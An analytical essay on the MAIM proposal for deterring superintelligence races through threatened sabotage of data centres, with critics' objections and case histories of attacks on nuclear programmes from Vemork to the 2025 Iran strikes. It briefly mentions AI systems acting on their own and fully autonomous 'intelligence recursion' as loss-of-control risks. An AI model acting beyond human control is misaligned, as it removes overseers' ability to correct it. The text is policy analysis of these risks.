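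Governments would also have to recognise the danger confidently enough to act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the stakes as American ones. This is a good reason to expect both governments to have plans for sabotage, but a weaker one to expect a president or general secretary to approve using them against another nuclear power's most valuable industry.

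### A forecast or a recommendation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, but they also advise those powers on how to maintain it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the paper as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. Varun Krovi, director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described it as "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*. A reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the paper on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, complained that it kept presenting what it recommended as inevitable.

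An unsigned reply to Wildeford and Delaney conceded that the paper could have been clearer, and it then separated MAIM's description of how states can act from its advice. The description is that states can watch and cripple rival projects that depend on large concentrations of chips, and that they have a motive to do so when a rival pulls far ahead or seems likely to lose control. The advice is that states should keep their own projects open to attack even if technology makes those projects easier to hide or protect.

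The advice depends on whether the description is accurate. If great powers are already prepared to sabotage each other, agreed rules could reduce an existing danger. If they are not, a government that publishes thresholds for attack and leaves its data centres exposed helps to create the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to several critics that the risks they raise come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM, but this reply works only if the description is accurate.

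The evidence for mutual threats of AI sabotage is mostly about what states could do and why they might want to. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Testifying at a House hearing, Beall (2025) compared the present to the Cuban missile crisis and said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted the United States to out-compete China but also to open a narrow dialogue on superintelligence, which might lead to a deal if the two sides could verify it. His testimony gave his own views and is not a statement of American doctrine.

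### The ladder and the rules around it

The paper's escalation ladder extends beyond strikes on data centres to wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the milder steps would probably make kinetic attacks unnecessary.

A state can also use the lower rungs to communicate, beginning with a limited disruption to show that it objects to a rival's project and may do more. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie the threat to especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that a rival that insists on developing AI at least has a reason to choose safer methods.

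Several further measures are meant to stop this signalling from escalating. States would tell each other in advance which activities would provoke sabotage. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also accept inspections, which might include checking where chips are and using AI to help examine what a data centre is doing. The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja think that verification and enforcement would make it more stable. They hope that fear of sabotage would persuade governments to accept inspectors they would otherwise refuse.

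The most unusual measure is for states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The reasoning is that a government that buries its data centres and refuses inspection appears to be preparing to rush to superintelligence, and a rival that sees the construction has a reason to strike before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja think a secret and heavily defended race would invite panic.

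But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and the locks, background checks and secure networks that keep thieves out also hinder a rival's saboteurs. Ordinary security could thus block the milder forms of sabotage while leaving the buildings exposed to missiles. A rival that had only missiles left would have to bomb a nuclear power or do nothing. The developer might well conclude that the rival would do nothing, and if that guess were wrong, the result would be a war that quieter sabotage might have avoided.

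Wildeford and Delaney outline an opposing strategy in which the United States hardens its AI industry, conceals its progress and commits in advance to massive retaliation. They admit that this is risky, but do not think it is obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed thresholds. Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience, a milder policy that also conflicts with the advice to stay vulnerable.

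### How the scheme differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, each nuclear power is deterred from attacking because the victim would very probably survive with enough weapons to devastate the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney identify seven conditions that make this deterrence work and find that AI sabotage clearly fails four and may fail the other three. The table sets out their comparison. Its first row covers the difference in timing, which Hendrycks and Khoja stress.

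| | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the response | After an attack begins | Before the feared capability exists |
| What provokes it | A nuclear launch | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
| Visibility | Launches are easy to detect | Developers may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge the ones they can see |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | An attacker can imitate others or deny involvement |
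| Surviving a first strike | The means of retaliation very probably survive | Unknown |
| Effect of the response | Near-certain devastation | Uncertain, since the target can rebuild or train elsewhere |
| Loss of control | Weapons are inert until someone launches them | An AI system might act on its own |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Governments have not adopted any such rules |

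Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test. MAD has lasted even though its own assumptions have come under strain, and MAIM does not rely on retaliation. A state disrupts a project because the project looks threatening, whether or not anyone has attacked, so it need not identify an attacker. The developer can also fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. MAIM aims only to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can build a system they can verify, rather than to secure permanent peace.

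The difference in timing answers some of the seven points, but it creates a problem that MAD does not have. Under MAD, a government can leave its rival's arsenal alone for decades and respond only to a launch. If it waits for proof under MAIM, its rival might already have a weapon that nobody can resist, so it must act on a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, it will have attacked a project that would have failed or posed no threat.

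Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which they call pre-emption, although most of it is better described as preventive. Wildeford and Delaney add in a footnote that, for countries outside the officially recognised nuclear powers, building a bomb already counts as crossing a red line. Attacks on nuclear programmes are thus a closer precedent for MAIM than the Cold War standoff. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

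### Seeing what a rival is doing

To sabotage a rival's AI project in time, a state needs good intelligence about it. Wildeford and Delaney think a developer might hide its data centres underground or spread training across many smaller sites. Even if the data centres are visible, outsiders may be unable to tell what the AI inside them can do. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a state with poor information might attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold adds that a sudden advance could catch governments by surprise.

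Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but deny that MAIM causes them. They argue that a government that did not know what a rival's laboratory was doing would be just as frightened without MAIM, and perhaps more inclined to attack rashly. They propose transparency as the remedy. The unsigned reply to Wildeford and Delaney adds that a recursion would probably take months and that a rival could detect it.

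Neither side settles whether a rival could detect a recursion. A satellite can show a data centre and its power lines, but not whether the AI systems inside are designing their successors or answering customers' questions. To find that out, a government needs a spy, a hacker or an inspector. Inspection would help most, but it requires the developer's consent, and a developer bent on dominance is the least likely to give it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state which hardens its projects and rejects transparency after repeated warnings has confirmed its hostile intentions. But such a state might simply be afraid of spies, as the United States and China both have reason to be.

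### Where to draw the line

AI improves in small steps, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single, unmistakable event. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". If each step is too small to justify an attack, a developer could reach superintelligence without giving its rival an obvious moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a suitable line, and that a huge fleet of AI systems building their successors without human help would clearly justify disruption. They also argue that a threat need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Courts, similarly, enforce laws that contain words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that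 "AGI" is too ill-defined a threshold to guide anyone's behaviour. They want to start with deliberately ambiguous lines and clarify them through continuing talks.

The recursion is a better line than AGI because it refers to an activity. But Hendrycks and Khoja define it as fully autonomous research, as distinct from AI-assisted research, and a laboratory could move from one to the other gradually. People might approve every experiment at first, then one in ten, then one in a thousand. An outsider could not easily tell when the research became autonomous, and the laboratory could keep a few people involved to stay within the rule.

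The power grid example offers only limited reassurance, because a cyberattack that blacks out a country is a sudden act that a rival can decide not to commit, whereas AI research is already under way and the developer has to be told how much of it to give up. A vague threat may persuade a rival to keep well away from an attack it had no pressing need to make, but it gives a company little help in deciding which experiment to cancel.

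### Time to decide

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thinks a recursion might be over in days or weeks. Rivals would then have no time to respond, and drawing the line at recursion would be useless. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. If the projections are wrong, states could use the same inspections and threats to enforce an earlier threshold, with a wider margin of safety.

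The ladder takes longer than a single attack. Suppose a government takes two months to establish that a recursion has begun and another month to agree on a response. It then tries three increasingly severe measures, waiting a month after each to see whether the developer stops, so six months pass before it reaches the most dangerous options. This is feasible if the recursion takes a year. If the recursion takes four months, the government must skip most of the warnings that were supposed to prevent a war, and if it takes three weeks, the government finds out too late.

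An earlier threshold restores some of this time. But the further a threshold is from superintelligence, the more crossing it resembles ordinary commercial research, and the harder it is to persuade anyone that doing so would bring an attack.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with the threats MAIM relies on is that attacking an AI project could bring retaliation. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and if the Americans expected this, they might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. Most people also currently regard training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous.

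Hendrycks and Khoja answer that opinion will change as national security officials come to understand the stakes, and that governments will then find sabotage easy to justify. Rehman and colleagues called the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage is self-defence against it. But a developer that sees itself as building medical tools or defending its country will not accept that it is seeking dominance, and its rival may lack the evidence to prove that it is.

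Hendrycks and Khoja state that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, but the main difficulty remains, because Wildeford and Delaney fear that the target would retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite the vague nuclear threat as proof that ambiguity works, yet that threat covers some of the cyberattacks that MAIM would require, such as one on a power plant that serves a data centre. If that threat has deterred China from attacking American infrastructure, it might deter China from sabotaging American AI too.

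A developer that does not know who damaged its training run cannot retaliate with confidence, but it also cannot tell which rival's red line it has crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja expect early sabotage to convey a message if talks have failed, which requires the target to know who sent it. The attacker could claim responsibility privately, but it would then lose the deniability that made the attack safe.

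Rehman and colleagues question whether even a believable threat would deter. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or carries on and is attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Abecassis similarly argues that sabotage would not do enough harm to a determined rival. Suppose that success would be worth 10 to the developer and that trying costs 1. If sabotage only ends the project, trying is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage exceeds 90%. If sabotage also brought a loss of 20, a chance of just over 30% would deter the developer. That loss would have to come from punishment, which MAIM was supposed to do without.

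Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop the rival from trying. The developer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. They also doubt that any state would press on regardless once it expected a robust response. The first part of this reply is stronger, but it changes what MAIM achieves. Making a rival spend money on concrete and guards slows the race without producing a stalemate, and states are supposed to avoid such hardening under MAIM.

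Domestic politics could also interfere. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American politicians might reject a sensible settlement with China because opponents would call it surrender to blackmail, or accept a bad one because voters feared war. Some Americans would also object to the scheme's purpose, because a stalemate would preserve the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

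### Unequal targets

MAIM assumes that the threats are mutual, but the United States and China present different targets. They differ in how many large data centres they have, where these are, how well they guard them and how much they depend on chips from Taiwan. If one country could sabotage the other's projects while protecting its own, it could block its rival's AI development, and the weaker country would have a strong reason to escape the arrangement.

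Even with equal access, the two states would not have the same amount at stake. A threat of sabotage in return may not deter the state that is behind, so the leader would have to threaten something else its rival values, which would extend the dispute beyond AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this objection directly. They come closest when they remark that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its best models. This suggests that the scheme is least stable where a state has nuclear weapons but few other ways to interfere. The unsigned reply to Wildeford and Delaney proposes that states which value stability should keep their computing centralised and open to view. The better protected country would then be giving up an advantage in return for a promise that its rival would stay vulnerable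 too. Simulations could be used to estimate how much damage each country could do to the other.

### Stokes's report and the Chinese reaction

Most of this debate is about scenarios in which China threatens an American lead. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration national security official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also considered scenarios in which the United States threatens a Chinese lead. CNAS published his report, *Superpowers and AGI*, in August 2026, and it soon led to headlines about bombing Chinese data centres.

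Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without predicting whether it will arrive, and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might sometimes prove unworkable. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI research the way it guides Silicon Valley. These premises are more cautious than those of Hendrycks and colleagues, and they weaken the case for a dangerous attack.

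None of the CNAS report's nine main recommendations calls for a strike. The closest is a scenario exercise to examine when and how Washington could keep China from reaching AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. The report also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, denying American technology to China's AI programme, and opening diplomatic channels to discuss AGI with China and with allies. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to arrange further talks.

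The report presents the attacks as options for what Stokes calls the "laggard state", in this scenario the United States after a surprise Chinese breakthrough. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes writes that such a state could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article, reports his reasoning that states already partly accept cyberattacks as normal practice below the level of war. He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. He notes that conventional munitions could destroy a data centre, but that bombing one would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

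Some of the coverage blurred the difference between listing an option and advising it. Wilkins introduces the passage on sabotage with "could". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* introduces the same quotation with "should", and says the report treats AGI as inevitable. The distinction matters, but the proposed exercise is still serious. Stokes wants American agencies to consider which facilities they would attack, with what weapons and on what intelligence, and an option that officials have rehearsed is easier to choose in a crisis. TechRadar reasonably asks whether China could claim the same right to bomb American data centres in self-defence.

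A commentary in the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official on Asia, had helped to found CNAS, and warned that extreme ideas could pass from the think tank into official policy. It called the report a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had moved from rules to fantasies of force, and said that China would not let the fantasy succeed. It also argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label supercomputers, chip plants, power grids or communications hubs a strategic threat.

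The Global Times commentary treated the report as one more form of American pressure on Chinese technology, with a potentially unlimited list of targets, although Stokes was writing about a particular case in which China was about to reach AGI first. This reaction counts against the expectation that opinion will soon accept sabotage as self-defence. However, the commentary is not a government statement, and it is little guide to whether China would give in to a threat of sabotage or has similar plans of its own.

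It also quoted Stokes's remark about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had sought policy influence from the start. He had been urging officials to study AI as their predecessors had studied nuclear weapons, a comparison Dir.bg reports. The conditions of a sabotage threat would have to be conveyed accurately to Beijing, and this remark from an online event had already been distorted in the retelling.

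## Case histories: attacks on nuclear programmes and the delay they bought

A threat of sabotage has little force if sabotage would barely slow the target. Nuclear programmes provide the best evidence of how much delay attacks cause, because states have attacked them repeatedly and inspectors, defectors and former scientists have since described what some of the targets were doing. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks by states since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

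A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or enriched uranium. Reactors produce plutonium from uranium, and engineers then separate it from the spent fuel. Enriched uranium contains a high share of U-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and most countries now concentrate it by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Making either material is usually the hardest part of building a bomb, so attackers have mostly targeted reactors, enrichment plants and their supplies.

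### Norwegian heavy water

Germany's wartime programme depended on heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. German physicists wanted it to slow the neutrons in a reactor, and their only supplier was the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. The Allies hoped that cutting off the supply would keep Germany from building a bomb.

A British commando raid on the Norwegian heavy water plant failed in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs trained in Britain wrecked the production cells in February 1943, but the Germans had them working again within months. That November, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant. Fuhrmann says the bombing set production back by a few months. The Germans then tried to move the heavy water to Germany, but in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across a lake. No raid had stopped production for long, but together they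 convinced the Germans that the site was not worth defending.

It is much less clear that the raids delayed a German bomb. The German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the programme stayed small while the Americans built factories. A misleading measurement had also helped persuade German physicists to rule out graphite, which the first American reactor used instead of heavy water. Their last large experiment, at Haigerloch in early 1945, failed to start a self-sustaining chain reaction, and they were short of uranium as well as heavy water.

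The raids may therefore have prevented Germany from building a working reactor. But a reactor was only the first step, and Germany had no plant to extract plutonium from the fuel. The raids perhaps delayed a reactor considerably but a bomb hardly at all, because Germany would have lost the war before it could build one. The Allies learned how far Germany was from a bomb only when their scientists reached the German laboratories. While they still feared a German bomb, the raids were a precaution that took few resources and did not risk starting a war, since the Allies were already fighting Germany.

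### Osirak

Estimates of the delay from Israel's raid on Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad, range from 15 years to below zero, which would mean the raid sped up Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq agreed to buy the 70-megawatt research reactor from France in 1975, after France declined to supply a type better suited to making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

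Israel tried covert methods before it bombed Iraq's reactor. In April 1979 its agents damaged the reactor cores with explosions at a factory near Toulouse, and they may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. Iranian jets hit the site in September 1980 but did little damage. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Israel argued that it had to strike before the reactor started up because bombing it later might have caused a meltdown.

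Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that the raid caused no substantial delay and may have sped the programme up. They disagree mainly about T₀, the date by which Iraq would have had a bomb if Israel had not attacked.

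That date depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made, and the estimates that Reiter collects differ by a factor of 25. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so the last column below divides that amount by the annual output.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi programme | 2 kg | 2½ years |
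| French government | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli government | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The US Congressional Research Service rated the reactor's weapons potential lower than any of them did. It thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make a single bomb, even if it evaded every inspection.

Evading inspection would have been difficult. French technicians worked at the site and reported daily, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have come every two to four weeks. Producing enough plutonium for one bomb would have required far more fuel than research did, and about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. France supplied the fuel and could have stopped the work by withholding it, and was also developing a replacement fuel that was much less useful for weapons.

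Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, thought that Iraq could have kept inspectors out on some pretext or produced plutonium between their visits. Iraq did exclude inspectors for several months after the Iranian raid in 1980. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His argument depends on France being willing to cut off a paying customer. France's later refusal to rebuild the reactor, even though Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay, is reasonable evidence that it was.

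After the raid, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a secret programme. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter their facilities, hide the heat they gave off and design buildings they could repair quickly after a bombing. On Jafar's advice, Iraq also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was destroyed while the secret work continued elsewhere.

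Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. In her policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for experience it could later use in a more suitable reactor without inspectors, and had never meant Osirak itself to produce plutonium for bombs. Reiter, however, describes a weapons effort before the raid, including an order from Saddam in December 1979 to build a bomb. The source for that order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose former co-author accused him of exaggerating.

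Tamsett makes the best case for the raid, arguing that the loss of the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to enrichment, which proved so difficult that it still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter answers that Iraq was making progress on enrichment. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more, and Jafar expected enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two by 1995. Iraq had also not solved several bomb-design problems that it would have faced with either material, so it would probably have had no bomb in 1991 even if Israel had never attacked.

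Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer are more convincing than Barak about the reactor, because inspectors and French fuel controls would have made T₀ very late. Their argument that the raid caused the secret programme to grow is weaker. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and would have had reasons to want a bomb anyway, so nobody can say how many of the 7,000 scientists Saddam would have hired without the raid.

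A shorter delay might still have been decisive. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued that the raid only delayed Saddam, but by just enough that he had no bomb when the Gulf War came, and sanctions and inspections shut the programme down after the war. That outcome owed a great deal to luck, since nobody in 1981 could have planned on Saddam invading Kuwait nine years later.

The bombing in 1991 also had limited success. American aircraft badly damaged several Iraqi nuclear plants, but many bombs missed. Israel had known the location of the reactor it bombed a decade earlier, but the United States did not know where some facilities were, or that they existed, so these escaped damage.

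### The Syrian reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. As at Osirak, it struck before the reactor had started operating. The strike caused heavy damage, and Syria then bulldozed the site, apparently to stop the IAEA and others from learning more about it. Israel had first asked George W. Bush to carry out the attack. He recalled in his memoirs that he had refused because bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel's strike caused very little blowback, and few governments objected.

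The raid on Syria's reactor may be the clearest success on record, although nobody can reliably estimate the delay. Syria had a single important site and relied on a foreign supplier. It would also have needed a plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and outsiders have never established that it had one, so T₀ is a guess. There is no evidence of a second reactor, but from 2011 civil war would have made any large secret project difficult, with or without the raid.

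The secrecy of the project also helped Israel. Syria had denied building a reactor, so it could not easily seek sympathy for losing one, and it could hide what it had been doing only by demolishing what remained.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware meant to delay Iran's nuclear programme without a visible attack. The United States feared that the enrichment plant at Natanz would enable Iran to build a bomb, and Israel was pressing for an air strike. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), Bush wanted an alternative to backing an Israeli strike or relying on diplomacy alone. American and Israeli agencies spent years preparing the malware. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing operators old readings that looked normal. For some time, managers at Natanz blamed the failures on human error.

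IAEA inspectors could not see the malware, but their centrifuge counts allowed Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) to estimate the damage in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* The number of installed centrifuges peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. By the following February, Iran had disconnected 1,804 of them in one section of the plant, and it replaced about 1,000 in all. Officials told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% of the machines might fail in a normal year, so Iran lost more than a normal year's failures within a few months. The researchers considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, though they could not rule out badly made parts.

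Yet the plant's output of enriched uranium rose significantly over the same months. The plant was designed for quick replacement of broken machines, and the operators may have prioritised those already enriching. Albright and colleagues still saw signs of trouble, because the plant produced far less than its design allowed and later used more uranium gas per kilogram of output. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported an update in which they called the effect significant but accepted that Iran had kept adding to its stock.

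Some early estimates of the delay were much longer than these counts suggest. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years. Broken machines alone can hardly account for that. If all 8,692 centrifuges had been equally productive, and Iran had needed a full year to replace 1,000 of them, it would have lost about 11.5% of a year's output, or six weeks. The same calculation for the 1,804 disconnected machines gives two and a half months. The real loss could have been larger, because many installed machines were not enriching at the time, and a high share of those that were may have broken. Engineers may also have spent months looking for the fault, or put off installing more machines. A delay of two years would have to come mostly from such indirect effects, which nobody outside Iran has measured.

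Later assessments were more sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, judged the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She thought the 2009 version had been neither very effective nor well timed, and that Iran might even have gained from it on balance. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who accepted at most "a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". It adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. These figures are hard to reconcile with a two-year standstill, though they don't rule out some delay, because the stock might have grown faster without Stuxnet. The growth continued until November 2013, when Iran agreed in negotiations to freeze parts of the programme.

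Stuxnet was meant to delay Iran's programme and also to persuade Israel to put off an attack. If it helped to persuade Israel, it contributed to the years of diplomacy that led to the freeze. Israel did not bomb Natanz until 2025, though Stuxnet may not have been the reason. The attack also had drawbacks. Iran made cyber forces a priority afterwards and in 2012 used malware that wipes computers. Stuxnet spread well beyond its target, and Albright and colleagues worried that hostile states could modify it and use it against American power grids. They gave more credit to the long effort to block Iran's illicit purchases abroad, which they thought had slowed the centrifuge programme significantly with very little collateral damage.

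### The strikes on Iran in 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and killed several of the programme's leading scientists. On 22 June, the United States dropped bunker-busting bombs on Natanz and Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, and hit a nuclear complex at Isfahan with missiles.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps had predicted many of the difficulties. They warned that Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have others nobody knew about, and had engineers who could rebuild without much foreign help. They also considered an attack less likely than the news coverage suggested, because states seldom bomb the nuclear sites of a country they have never fought. That reason no longer applied by 2025, because Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other's territory in 2024.

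The first official estimates of the delay differed widely. Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which soon leaked, put the delay at a few months. In July the Pentagon's spokesman put it at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, counts Iran with Iraq and Syria among the programmes that Israel has incapacitated.

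These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different capabilities. Iran might need only months to set up a small number of centrifuges, but years to restore enrichment on its former scale. Building a bomb is a further task, and Iran might manage it with a small plant if it still had highly enriched uranium.

Just before the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade and enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had been measuring this stock regularly. Within weeks of the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer check where the material was. Any estimate of how long the strikes had delayed a bomb then depended on assumptions about the stock, which was small enough to move in a few vehicles.

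Braut-Hegghammer had warned in 2011 that this would be the riskiest sort of target. Iran could already produce the material for a bomb, but its leaders did not seem to agree on building one, and she thought an attack might bring them to agree. Whether it did depends on what Iran's leaders decided, which cannot be judged from the damage to Fordow and Natanz.

### When attacks buy more time

The broadest comparison comes from Fuhrmann and Kreps, who collected every attack on nuclear facilities since 1941 that they could identify, along with cases in which a government seriously considered one. In a 2011 study, they examined whether 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime raids were less effective, because they often missed or because the attacker did not know where the important sites were.

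The peacetime result rests on only two strikes by their count, on Osirak and al-Kibar, and scholars still disagree about Osirak. Israel also chose both targets because a small force could destroy them. Governments often don't attack when they see a poor chance of success, so the record probably overstates how well a strike would do against a target chosen for its importance.

Some of the delay after a successful strike came from suppliers refusing to help. France would not rebuild Osirak, and Fuhrmann and Kreps suggest that an attack can stigmatise a programme so that foreign companies and governments avoid it. But this delays a programme only while it still depends on foreign help, and it did not deter every supplier. Iraq's later programme obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany despite the raid.

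The timing of an attack also matters. Braut-Hegghammer argues in her brief that a state at an early stage may decide that starting again would cost too much, while a state with advanced technology can rebuild faster and has more people with an interest in doing so. Between these stages, an attack may discourage one government but convince another that it needs a bomb to prevent the next attack. This seems right as a general tendency, but she offers it as a hypothesis, and there are too few known cases to test it properly.

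But an early strike is also the hardest to justify. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks worked best when the target was still far from a bomb, which is when international law gives them the least support. The attacker also knows least at that stage about whether the programme would succeed, so an attacker who wants a long delay runs a high risk of striking a programme that was not a threat. Osirak might never have produced enough plutonium for a bomb, and the German programme was already failing.

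Repeated attacks can prolong a delay, but they become harder to carry out. The Allies could attack Vemork again because they were at war and the plant could not be moved. Iraq was able to bomb Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr repeatedly in the 1980s for the same reasons. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that repeated strikes can be a lasting solution in peacetime, since each one leaves less room for negotiation. The target also learns what to protect. Iraq scattered its sites after 1981, and Iran built Fordow inside a mountain.

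None of these attacks removed the knowledge behind a programme. Iraq's physicists moved from plutonium to enrichment, and Iran's technicians kept replacing broken centrifuges. Murdering scientists removes some of that knowledge, at least where a programme depends on a few people, but Israel's suspected murders of Iraqi engineers and its killing of Iranian scientists left the wider workforce in place.

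An attack soon makes a nuclear programme harder to inspect. Iraq showed inspectors ruins, Syria levelled the evidence, and Iran suspended cooperation. The attacker then has to judge the next stage of the programme with less information than before, and Debs and Monteiro expect states in that situation to attack on weak evidence. A delay of one or two years could thus leave a government facing the same decision again while knowing less about its target.

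### From reactors to data centres

Osirak was Iraq's only suitable reactor, and Iraq could not replace it without France. A computing programme has no such single target, at least among its data centres. The companies that train advanced AI own many large sites, and they can move some of the work to another site or rent capacity from a competitor. An attacker would have to hit enough sites at once that the rest could not take over the work.

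The centrifuges at Natanz are a closer match for the chips in a data centre. In both cases, thousands of identical machines work together, some are always failing, and the operator keeps spares. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in a few months with the help of its own industry. A company that can buy chips freely might replace those in a damaged hall even faster, while a country under an embargo might not be able to replace them at all. Sabotage would therefore cause more delay if combined with export controls.

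Chip factories are more like Vemork, since there are few of them and they make something the programme cannot do without. But the Allies lost nothing they needed by bombing Vemork, whereas an attack on Taiwan's factories would slow the attacker's own programme too.

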